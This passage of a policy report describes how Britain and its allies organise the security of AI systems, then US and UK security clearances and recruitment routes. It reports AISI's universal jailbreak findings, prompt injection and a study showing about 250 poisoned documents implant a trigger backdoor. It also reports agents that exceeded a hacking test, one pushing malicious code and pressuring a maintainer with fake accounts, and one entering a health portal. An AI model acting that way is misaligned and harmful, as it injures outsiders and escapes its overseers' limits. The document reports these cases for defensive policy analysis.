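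Some researchers will also leave if they feel unwelcome, and take what they know with them. An employee of Ding's start-up compared him to Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who trained in the United States. American officials accused Qian of communist sympathies and took away his security clearance. He went back to China in 1955 and helped build its first satellite and its intercontinental missiles.

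## How does Britain organise the same work?

Britain divides the work between two intelligence agencies, a testing institute and a research partnership. The NCSC, part of GCHQ, works on defence against hackers. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of MI5, covers security risks involving people, buildings, investors and research ties. AISI tests models, and the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) studies how attackers could break AI systems and how to stop them.

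Britain's NCSC gives ordinary companies much the same help as CISA does, but it is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, rather than a separate agency like CISA. A developer that would rather not deal with an intelligence agency therefore has less choice about whom to call. The advantage is that NCSC analysts can use GCHQ's secret intelligence without asking another agency for it.

| Body | Main concern | Can it give a developer orders? | Published money |
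|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC | Hackers | No | None separately; it shares the intelligence agencies' single account |
| NPSA | Spies, insiders, physical security, risky partners | No | None separately; same account |
| AISI | What models can do, and how well their safeguards work | No | £66 million a year, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| LASR | Research on attacking and defending AI | No | £8.2 million at its launch |

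### What the NCSC has written for people who build AI

Much of the NCSC's writing on AI is for people who fear it. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC warned that attackers now exploit newly published software flaws within days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten that delay. It also warned that developers rushing to release new models will "almost certainly" put speed ahead of security, which helps state-linked hackers, as Greenberg reported for the technology news site DIGIT.

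The NCSC's main early advice to developers was *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which it published with CISA in November 2023. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed it. It covers the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems, and advises developers to treat model weights, training data and logs as valuable assets. It also warns that attackers can reconstruct a model by querying it, as in distillation.

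The government turned this advice into a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025, with the NCSC's help. The code has 13 principles. A developer should, for example, keep track of its models and data, check its suppliers, watch how a system behaves in use, and delete models securely when it retires them. The European standards body ETSI adopted the principles as a technical specification that April and later as a full European standard. Standards matter here because a hospital or bank can write one into a contract and send an auditor to check it, which is hard to do with general advice.

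Even so, the standard is a baseline for anyone who supplies AI, including a small company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model. A leading lab that met every principle might still fall far short of RAND's top security level, which is meant to stop the most capable states.

In September 2025, the NCSC and AISI supported schemes that invite outsiders to report ways round a model's safeguards, much as researchers report software flaws. That December, the NCSC argued that developers may never fully fix prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that a model will read, because language models don't reliably separate instructions from the material they are processing. It said developers should therefore limit the damage a model can do if it follows such instructions.

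The most direct British advice to leading developers in 2026 came from the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October, argues that risks now appear earlier, while a company is still developing a model, so checks just before release come too late for some of them. The paper draws on AISI's work with CAISI and stresses that AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements". Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since promised that AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

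The NCSC will next work with AISI and the culture department, which has a cyber minister, on ways to respond to and contain incidents in which AI agents break into real systems, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026).

### MI5's advice and the law behind it

The NPSA replaced an earlier MI5 advisory centre in March 2023. Its staff advise on physical and personnel security. If an AI company were opening a London office, for example, an NPSA adviser might ask who cleans the building at night, whether people in the street can see the screens, and how many employees could walk out with a valuable file.

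The authority and the NCSC publish *Secure Innovation*, guidance for technology start-ups on choosing investors, suppliers and partners. The authority also runs *Trusted Research*, which helps academics find out who is really paying for a joint project and what the partner may do with the results. Its *Think Before You Link* campaign is about fake recruiters on professional networking sites. In October 2023 MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said that Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online.

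A company can ignore all this advice. If a spy gets in, MI5 can obtain warrants to intercept communications but must leave arrests to the police. The main law the police would use is the National Security Act 2023, which makes it a crime to obtain or disclose a trade secret for a foreign power. The maximum sentence is 14 years. Prosecutors must show that the person intended to benefit a foreign power, or acted on behalf of one and knew or should have known it.

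Someone like Linwei Ding might therefore escape this charge in Britain too. He might even be harder to prosecute there, because English law has no general crime of trade secret theft. An engineer who took designs for a private start-up could be sued, but prosecutors would have to see whether fraud or computer misuse laws covered what he did.

The government has firmer powers over investors. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, anyone who wants more than a quarter of a company working on certain kinds of AI must get approval first, and ministers can block the deal. They can also block sales of technology, and in July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. These powers let ministers stop people from getting technology by buying it, which network security can't do.

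### AISI's security work

The government set up AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. When it was renamed, the institute also gained a team on criminal misuse and a "deepening partnership with the national security community", according to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*. In the same announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he hoped Claude could help government agencies improve public services. Britain was thus courting a supplier whose models it also tests, as the US government does.

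Some of AISI's links with the intelligence agencies come through its staff. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in early 2026, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, and other staff came from national security posts. By November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute remains a civilian body. Its website lists it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, although the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now represents a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

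AISI studies several kinds of risk, and its research on safeguards is the closest to protecting AI. Safeguards are the measures that make a model refuse dangerous requests or that block dangerous answers before they reach the user. AISI's testers look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a range of forbidden questions. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said it had found one in every system it tested, but that they were getting harder to find. For questions about biological weapons, its experts needed ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

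Safeguards don't stop a thief who already has the weights, so a company could do very well in AISI's tests and still have weak defences against theft.

The institute has also studied sabotage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of a model's training data, which would make large models harder to corrupt. They added harmful documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to the training data of models of different sizes. About 250 documents were enough to make models of every size they tried produce gibberish in response to the phrase, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much data as the smallest.

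The effect was deliberately harmless, and the largest model was small by the standards of leading labs. A hidden flaw in a coding assistant might be harder to plant. Still, a state trying to sabotage a model might need to tamper with far less training data than developers had assumed, which strengthens the case for checking where data comes from.

AISI also has to look after the models that companies lend it. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. With support from the NCSC, it restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. It could resume most of its testing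 by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

These changes protect outsiders from the model, but some of them should also make theft harder. For example, if a test machine can reach only approved addresses, an intruder will find it harder to send anything out. The changes would do less to stop a tester from photographing a screen or passing on a password. For that, AISI depends on vetting and on limiting who can use each model.

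### How AISI's budget compares with CAISI's

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Its funding is about eight times CAISI's budget. AISI also has over £15 million for grants to outside researchers and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Bloomberg called it the world's best-funded government AI body of its kind.

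The gap is growing. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI's testing, research and standards work, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the institute spent that over three years on top of its present budget, it would have £106 million a year.

The comparison slightly overstates Britain's lead, because AISI's budget also covers work on whether chatbots manipulate people and how society will cope with AI. The US government also has the NSA, which tests models with its own staff and money. But the difference between the civilian testers is real, and AISI has had an easier time than CAISI, which has struggled to keep a director.

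### LASR and its partners

LASR began in November 2024 with £8.2 million from a government security fund (LASR, 2024). That is about what AISI spends in six weeks. The government called the money initial funding and invited companies to add to it.

The laboratory is a network of existing organisations. According to the University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research*, the partners include GCHQ, the NCSC, the Foreign Office, the Alan Turing Institute, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, a company that runs workspaces and innovation programmes. Oxford's contribution includes research on the AI supply chain.

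The arrangement lets people with secret knowledge suggest problems to people without it. Suppose GCHQ learns that a foreign service is interested in corrupting the models that sort satellite images. GCHQ might ask a university team to study how to detect such tampering, without revealing why. The team could publish a general method, which a company could turn into a product. Start-ups and other outsiders can apply to join a network and use a shared workspace in east London. LASR also has a research project with the network equipment maker Cisco, GCHQ and the NCSC.

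When LASR opened, *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* said that AISI seemed to do much of the same work. Both study how people attack models, but AISI concentrates on the most advanced models and deals directly with the companies that make them. LASR can study any AI system, including the smaller ones in factories and military equipment. AISI is therefore the more useful contact for a leading AI lab, while a British start-up that sells tools for detecting poisoned data would probably get more from LASR.

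### Posts, pay and clearance

AISI is the most open of the four about pay. In 2025 it advertised jobs for research scientists and engineers at salaries between £65,000 and £145,000. These salaries combine ordinary civil service pay with an allowance for technical skills, which made up more than half the total in the most senior posts.

Researchers in the safeguards team try to get round a model's defences, automate the attacks that work, and explain them to the developer so it can fix them. Research engineers build the software and simulated networks that the tests run on. The institute also needs security engineers to protect its own systems. Their job is much like security engineering at an AI lab, except that the models belong to several competing companies.

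New AISI staff have to pass the government's basic pre-employment check. In its advertisements, AISI also strongly preferred people who could pass a counter-terrorist check, and said that some posts need higher clearance. GCHQ and MI5 require much more. An NCSC security researcher, who might spend months looking for weaknesses in one piece of AI software, normally needs developed vetting, the level for regular access to top secret material. So does an MI5 investigator. GCHQ and MI5 also recruit only British citizens, which rules out many of the world's AI researchers. LASR's academic researchers are employed and paid by their universities, and those who do only open research may need no clearance.

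Converted into dollars, the top AISI salary is roughly what the NSA offers its senior AI security mathematicians, but well below what leading labs pay. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) still credit AISI with drawing excellent technical people into government. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Early access to the best models is presumably part of the attraction, so losing that access would also make staffing harder.

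### Protecting models that belong to Americans

Most leading AI developers are American, and Britain has little say over how they guard model weights in Texas or California. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google owns it. Britain can protect the part of the industry on its own soil: the staff and offices of the American labs, DeepMind's researchers, start-ups, universities and data centres.

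Britain has gone further than the United States on data centres. It made them part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024, while American officials are still debating whether AI should have its own sector. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had not passed by the end of November 2026, would bring data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT under security rules. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The United States plans to allow 72 hours.

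The government also plans to amend the bill to cover serious AI incidents and near misses. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the effect would depend on which organisations the rules cover and what counts as an incident. She added that prompt reporting does not help if nobody notices the incident for months. If the duties apply only to data centres and essential services, a developer that rents computers in London might have few duties itself.

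Britain needs American goodwill to get early access to American models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, and added, "Because they're American companies."

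By 11 October the administration had changed its mind, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters summarised in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The next day, Narayan announced that AISI was again testing leading models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The interruption may have set AISI back less than it appears, because the institute had paused its riskiest cyber tests for much of the same period anyway. But it showed that the US government could cut off AISI's main source of work with a request.

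The American position has some merit. A model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them, and each additional tester gives spies another target. But AISI has found dozens of weaknesses in models before their release. Delaying access by a few weeks while American systems are patched seems easier to defend than refusing it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the defence think tank RUSI, raises the wider objection that a narrow group of officials increasingly decides who may use these models, on terms that others can't see.

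Britain could pass a law requiring developers to submit models to AISI. Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". Such a law might work for models that companies want to sell in Britain, but a developer could respond by delaying their release there. It would not affect a model that a company uses only in its American offices.

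Britain and the United States share intelligence more steadily than they share models, because GCHQ and the NSA have exchanged it under a formal agreement since 1946. For example, British officials learned of the encryption weaknesses of 2026 from the Americans. An NSA warning about an attack on a lab's London office could reach the NCSC in the same way.

In return, Britain offers its own intelligence and AISI's skill at testing. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, which other institutes and non-profits use. On 30 November Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries. This may make Britain less dependent on any one partner, but countries without leading developers can't give AISI early access to new models, which is what it needs most.

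### Australia, Canada and Japan

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten other countries, many of which had British help. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 and has published a guide to red-teaming AI systems that covers attacks such as prompt injection and poisoned data. Canada opened one in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. These institutes mainly try to make AI safe for its users, but they also help protect AI itself when their tests reveal how an attacker could corrupt a model or take control of it.

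Cyber agencies deal more directly with theft. Guidance that the Australian and Canadian agencies issued with the NSA in April 2024 covers protecting model weights, running penetration tests and securely deleting parts no longer in use, SecurityWeek reported. Later guidance from the NSA and its allies recommends checking a model's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. The code no longer matches if someone has altered the model, TechInformed notes, but the check can't detect sabotage from before the developer made the fingerprint.

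The Australian government's cyber security website published *Securing AI testing environments* around November 2026. The subject was topical in Australia because an OpenAI agent had got into the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the intrusion did not become known for months.

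## How does a security clearance work, and whom does it exclude?

A security clearance is an official decision that a person may see classified information up to a stated level. Almost every job at the NSA requires one, and so do many AI security posts elsewhere in government. People can't apply for a clearance on their own; an agency must want to employ them, or a contractor must need them for classified work. An AI researcher therefore can't get a clearance before looking for a job.

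### Levels and steps in the United States

American officials classify information by how much they would expect a leak to harm national security. They expect damage from a leak of Confidential information, serious damage from Secret, and exceptionally grave damage from Top Secret. Some intelligence is also compartmented, which means that even people with a Top Secret clearance need separate approval to see it. This includes much of what the NSA learns from intercepted messages.

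The steps below mostly follow the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* page. Agencies vary the order, and some skip the polygraph.

1. The agency makes a conditional job offer, which is how it sponsors the applicant.
2. The applicant fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about past addresses and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and criminal record.
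3. The applicant takes a polygraph test and may have a psychological or medical examination.
4. Investigators check credit and government records, then interview the applicant and their friends, neighbours, supervisors and co-workers.
5. An official called an adjudicator decides whether to grant the clearance.
6. If the job involves compartmented information, the agency also decides whether to approve access to it.
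7. Once the person has started work, automated checks keep looking for new problems, such as an arrest or a large debt.

Adjudicators apply 13 guidelines, which the Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) reprints in full. The guidelines cover subjects such as money, alcohol, drugs, foreign influence and misuse of computers. Adjudicators must weigh the applicant's whole life, so an old debt that someone is paying off need not disqualify them. But "any doubt" counts against the applicant. Adjudicators may not reject someone solely for having had counselling, or solely because of the examiner's reading of a polygraph chart, though they may count what the person admits during the test.

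The automated checks in the last step are called continuous vetting. Officials used to reinvestigate people every few years, but the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, ended almost all routine reinvestigations in June 2026. The new system finds problems sooner, but someone still has to look into them. In spring 2026, the number of alerts waiting for an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council, which oversees vetting reform, rates its own progress in this area as poor.

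### How long it takes

The latest official clearance times come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) and from DCSA's figures for defence contractors, which ClearanceJobs published.

| What the figure covers | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation only, all cases, April to June 2026 | 57 days | 82 days |
| Whole process across government, fastest 90 per cent of cases, January to March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
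| Whole process for contractors, all cases, latest figures | 197 days | 243 days |

The council's figures also include some jobs of similar sensitivity that don't need a clearance. Its 148-day figure is about twice the government's 75-day target, and it leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. Those cases probably involve many people who have lived abroad or have foreign relatives, as many AI researchers have.

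Investigations have become much faster. The average time for the quickest 90 per cent of the most sensitive ones fell from 157 days in the summer of 2025 to 67 days in the spring of 2026. For contractors, the longest stage is now adjudication, which follows the investigation. A Top Secret case spends 97 days in investigation and 126 in adjudication. For federal employees in the summer of 2025, investigation was the longer stage, taking 168 of the 220 days, according to Jones's *What DCSA Actually Does*.

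All these numbers are less reliable than they look. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that some clearance statistics for spring 2024 were inaccurate or incomplete, partly because DCSA made a calculation error. The council's main report gives 67 days, but its supplement gives 60 for the same measure.

About 80 per cent of new federal workers can start after a preliminary check, before the final decision. In the spring, this check took around 24 days for the most sensitive jobs, although only about half of agencies supplied data. But about 250 CISA recruits were waiting for clearances in September, and the NSA makes no final offer until vetting is complete.

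### One application to the NSA

Suppose a 30-year-old machine-learning engineer in San Francisco applies for a job at the AISC. She is an American citizen. Her husband was born in India and is a US permanent resident but not a citizen, and his parents still live in Pune. The dates below are invented, but they fit the six months to a year that the NSA's *Apply Your Expertise To The Mission* page gives for hiring, and the average of nine to twelve months for vetting across the intelligence agencies.

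| Date | Step | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | She applies online | She lacks a required qualification |
| 15 February | Video interview | The manager prefers someone else |
| 22 March | Conditional offer, with a salary | She takes a job at an AI lab instead |
| 5 April | She submits Standard Form 86 | She has left out a relative or an address |
| April and May | Security staff ask for more about her husband's family | She replies late and the NSA stops the process |
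| 1 June to 27 August | Background investigation | A former colleague contradicts her form |
| 13 to 15 September | Polygraph, psychological tests and an interview with a psychologist | She admits to something she had concealed |
| 20 September to 4 January 2028 | Adjudication | The adjudicator has doubts about a foreign tie |
| 5 January | Final offer | Someone else has filled the post |
| 31 January | First day at Fort Meade | |

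Investigation and adjudication take up more than half of her year. The NSA doesn't publish how long each step takes, but ClearanceJobs' *NSA Pre-Employment Processing and Application Timelines* (2023) includes dates posted by one real applicant. The applicant interviewed for the job in November 2022, then received a conditional offer and completed the form in February. The NSA asked for more information in July, and an investigator conducted an interview in August. Nine months after the job interview, the applicant still didn't know when the polygraph would be.

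The engineer's marriage won't disqualify her. Until 2008, the immediate family members of anyone with access to compartmented intelligence generally all had to be American citizens. A senior official could make an exception only for a "compelling need", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Directive Eases Clearance Restrictions on Foreign Ties* (2008). Adjudicators now ask whether a relationship creates a heightened risk that someone could pressure or manipulate the applicant. Jones points out in *Marrying or Living With a Foreign National* that the guideline on shared living quarters applies regardless of the other person's citizenship.

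The adjudicator would therefore want to know what her husband's parents do, how often the couple talk to them, and whether they own property in India. The adjudicator would also consider whether India's government tries to obtain American secrets. If her father-in-law is a retired schoolteacher and she has spent her whole life in California, her American ties should outweigh the foreign ones. If he works in a government weapons laboratory, her chances are worse, though she has done nothing wrong. The agencies don't appear to publish how often they reject people over a foreign spouse.

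Her answers on her own form may put her application at greater risk. Cannabis is legal in California but not under federal law, so she has to declare that she has used it. Recent use could delay or end her application, and lying about it is often worse, because adjudicators treat lies as evidence that they can't trust the applicant.

She could also do everything right and still not get the job, because the NSA vets several candidates for each permanent post, according to its *Application Process* page. If someone else gets the post, a recruiter looks for another one for her, and if there is none, the agency stops processing her application. During the vetting, investigators may contact her current employer, so her boss could learn months in advance that she wants to leave.

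### Keeping, moving and using a clearance

When an employee leaves the NSA, she immediately loses access to classified information. Under the traditional rule, another agency or contractor can reactivate her eligibility within about two years without a full new investigation. After that, she would have to start again. The government is now introducing a procedure for people who return, called re-establishment of trust.

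Moving directly to another employer can be quick. The Defense Department takes up to two days on average to accept someone already vetted by another part of the department. Intelligence agencies are slower. They may reuse an investigation less than seven years old, but they warn applicants that an existing clearance may not speed up the process.

The engineer could find it especially hard to move between agencies because of her husband. Under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Directive 704* (2008), an agency can approve someone with close foreign relatives by recording an exception to the usual standards. But other intelligence agencies only have to accept approvals without exceptions. If hers had one, the CIA could insist on reviewing her again. An unresolved alert from continuous vetting can also block a move, and contractors complain that they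 don't know when DCSA will resolve one.

A cleared person outside government also needs a cleared employer. Before a company can hold classified contracts, an agency or an existing contractor has to sponsor it, and DCSA has to examine its management, security and foreign ownership. DCSA aims to finish 90 per cent of these reviews within 14 days of receiving the papers. If foreign investors have too much influence, the company must limit it, for example by keeping them away from classified work. A developer that has raised billions of dollars abroad could find this harder than clearing its staff.

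People may read compartmented information only in a place that the government has approved, usually one with controlled entry, protection against eavesdropping and no mobile phones. Members of the government's industrial security advisory committee, NISPPAC (2026), heard at a March meeting that small contractors and universities can use a service provider's systems for Secret and Top Secret work instead of building their own facilities. Industry representatives there were still frustrated by the process for approving contractors' access to compartmented information, which they said had not improved for more than a year.

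These rules make a secret warning much less useful. If the NSA tells a lab's cleared security chief about a planned break-in, the chief has to go to an approved room to read the details and can't repeat them to the uncleared engineers who run the servers. Unless the NSA also supplies a version the chief can share, the engineers may have to change their defences without knowing why.

### Security Check and Developed Vetting in Britain

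British applicants need a sponsor too. The Security Check (SC) is for people who regularly see Secret information and occasionally see Top Secret material under supervision. Officials check criminal, financial and security service records but don't usually interview the applicant. The higher level, Developed Vetting (DV), adds a closer look at the person's finances, interviews with people who know them, and a long, often intimate interview with a vetting officer. Neither normally involves a polygraph. An SC usually takes weeks and a DV takes months.

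Applicants should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years for an SC and ten for a DV, because officials find it hard to check time spent abroad. Sponsors can sometimes make exceptions. The rule can exclude British citizens as well as foreigners. Someone who has just finished a six-year doctorate in California might struggle to get either clearance, even though AISI wants people with that kind of training.

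An SC does not generally require British citizenship. An Indian researcher who has lived in London for six years could obtain one for an AISI post open to foreigners, but GCHQ would reject the same person.

### What citizenship rules do to the pool

The American rule is stricter. Only US citizens can have access to compartmented intelligence, unless the director of national intelligence or a deputy approves an exception. The agency requesting the exception must explain its compelling need for the person in a letter. Dual citizens can apply to the NSA.

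Clearance requirements exclude a large share of the people who know most about advanced AI. In July 2023, about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad, according to a Georgetown University research centre cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. In another count, 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Nearly three-quarters of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions.

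None of these figures measures how many researchers the rule excludes. The 70 per cent includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied in Europe. Some citizens also have family ties that would make a clearance slow or doubtful. We therefore don't know what proportion could start a job at the NSA within a year.

The NSA doesn't need most of these people for its ordinary work, because it recruits mathematicians and security specialists, and plenty of them are American. The citizenship rule matters more when the government suddenly needs someone who has trained a very large model. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) lists clearances among the main obstacles to bringing in outside experts during an AI emergency, because they take a long time and many are open only to citizens. In an emergency, intelligence agencies can grant access to compartmented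 information for up to a year, but the citizenship requirement still applies.

### Should officials vet developers' own staff?

Neither the AI companies nor the government appears to publish how many lab employees hold clearances. Probably few of them could read a secret warning today. The former intelligence officers whom OpenAI and Anthropic have hired lost their access when they changed jobs, and a lab would have to sponsor them again.

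Clearing more people for this purpose would be fairly simple. The adjudication guidelines already cover government contractors and people at certain other private companies who need classified information. If each leading developer had ten cleared people in security and senior management, the NSA could at least tell someone there why it was worried. It is hard to see a strong objection to this if the staff volunteer.

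Checking everyone who handles valuable models is much more contentious. In its June memorandum, the White House listed help with personnel vetting among the services it might offer developers. The alternative might look like the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which required a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, "whether inside or outside the United States", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so its foreign employees lost access along with the customers.

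On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick exempted those employees from the licence rule for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department soon lifted the whole order, but nothing prevents a similar order about the next model. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American labs from the most advanced models, until the industry objected.

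Just Security argues that careful vetting is the way to avoid such bans. Defence and semiconductor companies already employ foreigners under technology control plans, which specify who may see what. They need these plans because showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts legally as exporting it to that person's country. A lab could do the same, with checks that depend on what each person can reach:

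- Most staff would go through only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
- Those who use unreleased models, or test them for dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking, would also answer questions about travel to certain countries and contacts there.
- The few who can move model weights or switch off safeguards would face something close to a government clearance, with continuous checks.

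Chinese citizens would still face the most difficulty. The government generally refuses licences to share military technical data with them, so a lab might have to exclude them from some weapons tests.

Besides searching intelligence files, officials could help labs work around a disclosure requirement in California law. An employer there that buys a background report from an outside firm must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers and let them ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". Under Just Security's proposal, the government would keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation.

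Someone who fails to get a clearance normally has some right to a review, but a researcher who loses a job because of a confidential recommendation might never learn about it.

Vetting would also miss some thieves. Linwei Ding joined Google three years before his first known contact with a Chinese start-up, so a check when he was hired might have found nothing. Continuous vetting might have detected the months he later spent in China. But the CIA officer Aldrich Ames spied for Moscow for nine years with a Top Secret clearance, and passed two polygraph tests in that time.

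Clearing 5,000 lab employees would add only about 4 per cent to DCSA's caseload, which stood at more than 120,000 pending investigations in the spring of 2026. Delay would burden the labs more than the government. A researcher with several offers is unlikely to wait five months for permission to start, and China is recruiting foreign AI experts, including people with no previous ties to the country.

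Discrimination is a more serious problem. The government's guidelines prohibit discrimination based on national origin, but adjudicators must also consider which country an applicant's relatives live in. An engineer with parents in Shanghai will therefore face more questions than one with parents in Toronto, even if the officials are fair. A lab that chose to copy the government's citizenship rule could break the law, because American employers generally can't reject permanent residents or refugees for not being citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship.

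Developers also have reason to worry about giving officials a say in hiring. The Trump administration dismissed CAISI's director within days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. Officials who wanted to punish a company could delay its candidates or advise against its best researchers, and claim that the reasons were secret. The company could ignore the advice, but that would be risky if it wanted government contracts or permission to export its models.

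These objections are much stronger for most of a lab's few thousand employees than for the small group who can copy weights, where one bad hire could steal the developer's most valuable asset. A lab that wanted official help could ask for it only for that small group, keep the final decision for itself, and insist that rejected candidates can appeal to someone outside the agency that advised against them.

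## How do people enter these jobs, and what do they earn?

No US program recruits people solely to protect AI developers. Most people who do this work first join a security agency as students, soldiers, temporary technologists or experienced specialists, and move to AI later. Nearly all these jobs are open only to US citizens, mainly because they require security clearances.

| Route | Who can apply | Commitment | Latest public number |
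|---|---|---|---|
| CyberCorps scholarship | Full-time cybersecurity students who are citizens or permanent residents | As many years of public service as of scholarship, up to three | 5,341 graduates by October 2025 |
| NSA student and development programmes | Citizens | Depends on the programme | None |
| Military cyber service | People who meet the armed forces' entry standards | A contract of several years | None for AI security |
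| Policy fellowship | Depends on the fellowship | Usually one or two years | None for AI security |
| US Tech Force | Mostly early-career technologists | Two years | About 500 at work in November 2026 |
| Direct hire | Citizens who meet the requirements of a particular post | Usually none | None for AI security |

### CyberCorps and the 2025 cuts

CyberCorps pays for students' cybersecurity degrees if they agree to work for the government afterwards. The National Science Foundation (NSF) runs it with the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. Students receive tuition and a living allowance for up to three years. Agencies can then hire them without an open competition.

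The NSA has hired 846 graduates of the CyberCorps scholarship program since 2001, more than any other employer, according to NSF's *2025 SFS Biennial Report* (2026). CISA has hired 135 and the FBI 113. Permanent residents can hold the scholarship but can't work at the NSA, which hires only citizens.

In 2026 the programme became CyberAICorps, which covers the security of AI systems as well as the use of AI in cybersecurity. NSF and the NSA had already developed a course of study called SecureAI on protecting AI systems from design to retirement. SecureAI is probably the closest a federal scholarship comes to training people to guard an AI lab. Few graduates can have taken it yet, because experts only finished working out its content in September 2024 and NSF recently announced the first awards under the new name.

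The scholarship is a good deal as long as the government is hiring. Graduates have 18 months to start an approved job. If they don't, they must repay the money, and whatever they can't repay becomes a loan with interest from the date of the award.

Defense One (2025) reported that agencies including NASA and the health department began cancelling job offers to CyberCorps students in February 2025. Some students faced debts of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to CyberScoop. The NSA also stopped hiring under a Pentagon freeze dated 28 February. Senator Gillibrand's office published a letter warning that the freeze would drive holders of a separate Pentagon cyber scholarship into private industry, after the Pentagon had budgeted more than $100,000 a year for each of them.

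That autumn, OPM promised a "mass deferment" to give CyberCorps graduates more time to find jobs, according to CyberScoop's *OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs*. The programme took no new students that term and reopened in January 2026. CISA invited CyberCorps graduates to apply for full-time posts that month but later cancelled its summer internships for current students because of funding problems at its parent department, according to the newsletter CyberMaterial.

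NSF reports that 95.3 per cent of graduates have found a qualifying post, but that figure covers the programme's whole history up to October 2025. People who graduated in May 2025 had until about November 2026 to find a post, so the figure can't show how many of them failed to find one. The government rarely forgives the debt. Between 2018 and 2025, it released only 18 students from all or part of their obligation.

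The job market had begun to tighten before the cuts. The programme's January 2024 job fair had about two students for every agency representative, and the fair a year later had nearly three. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has urged the government to make hiring more predictable for these students and to try harder to keep them.

### Training inside the NSA and the armed forces

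The NSA also trains people itself. Its Stokes scholarship has traditionally paid for students' degrees while they work at the agency each summer. In return, they must work there for one and a half times as long as the agency supported their studies. Graduates can instead join a development programme as paid employees, usually for about three years, moving between offices and taking courses. A new mathematician might spend eight months studying encryption and the next eight testing software for weaknesses. Applicants must go through vetting first, so students usually apply about a year ahead.

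The Pentagon's SMART scholarship covers a broader range of fields, and its holders may end up working on rockets. It offers full tuition, summer internships and a civilian defence job, according to *7 UCF Engineering Students Awarded SMART Scholarships* (2026).

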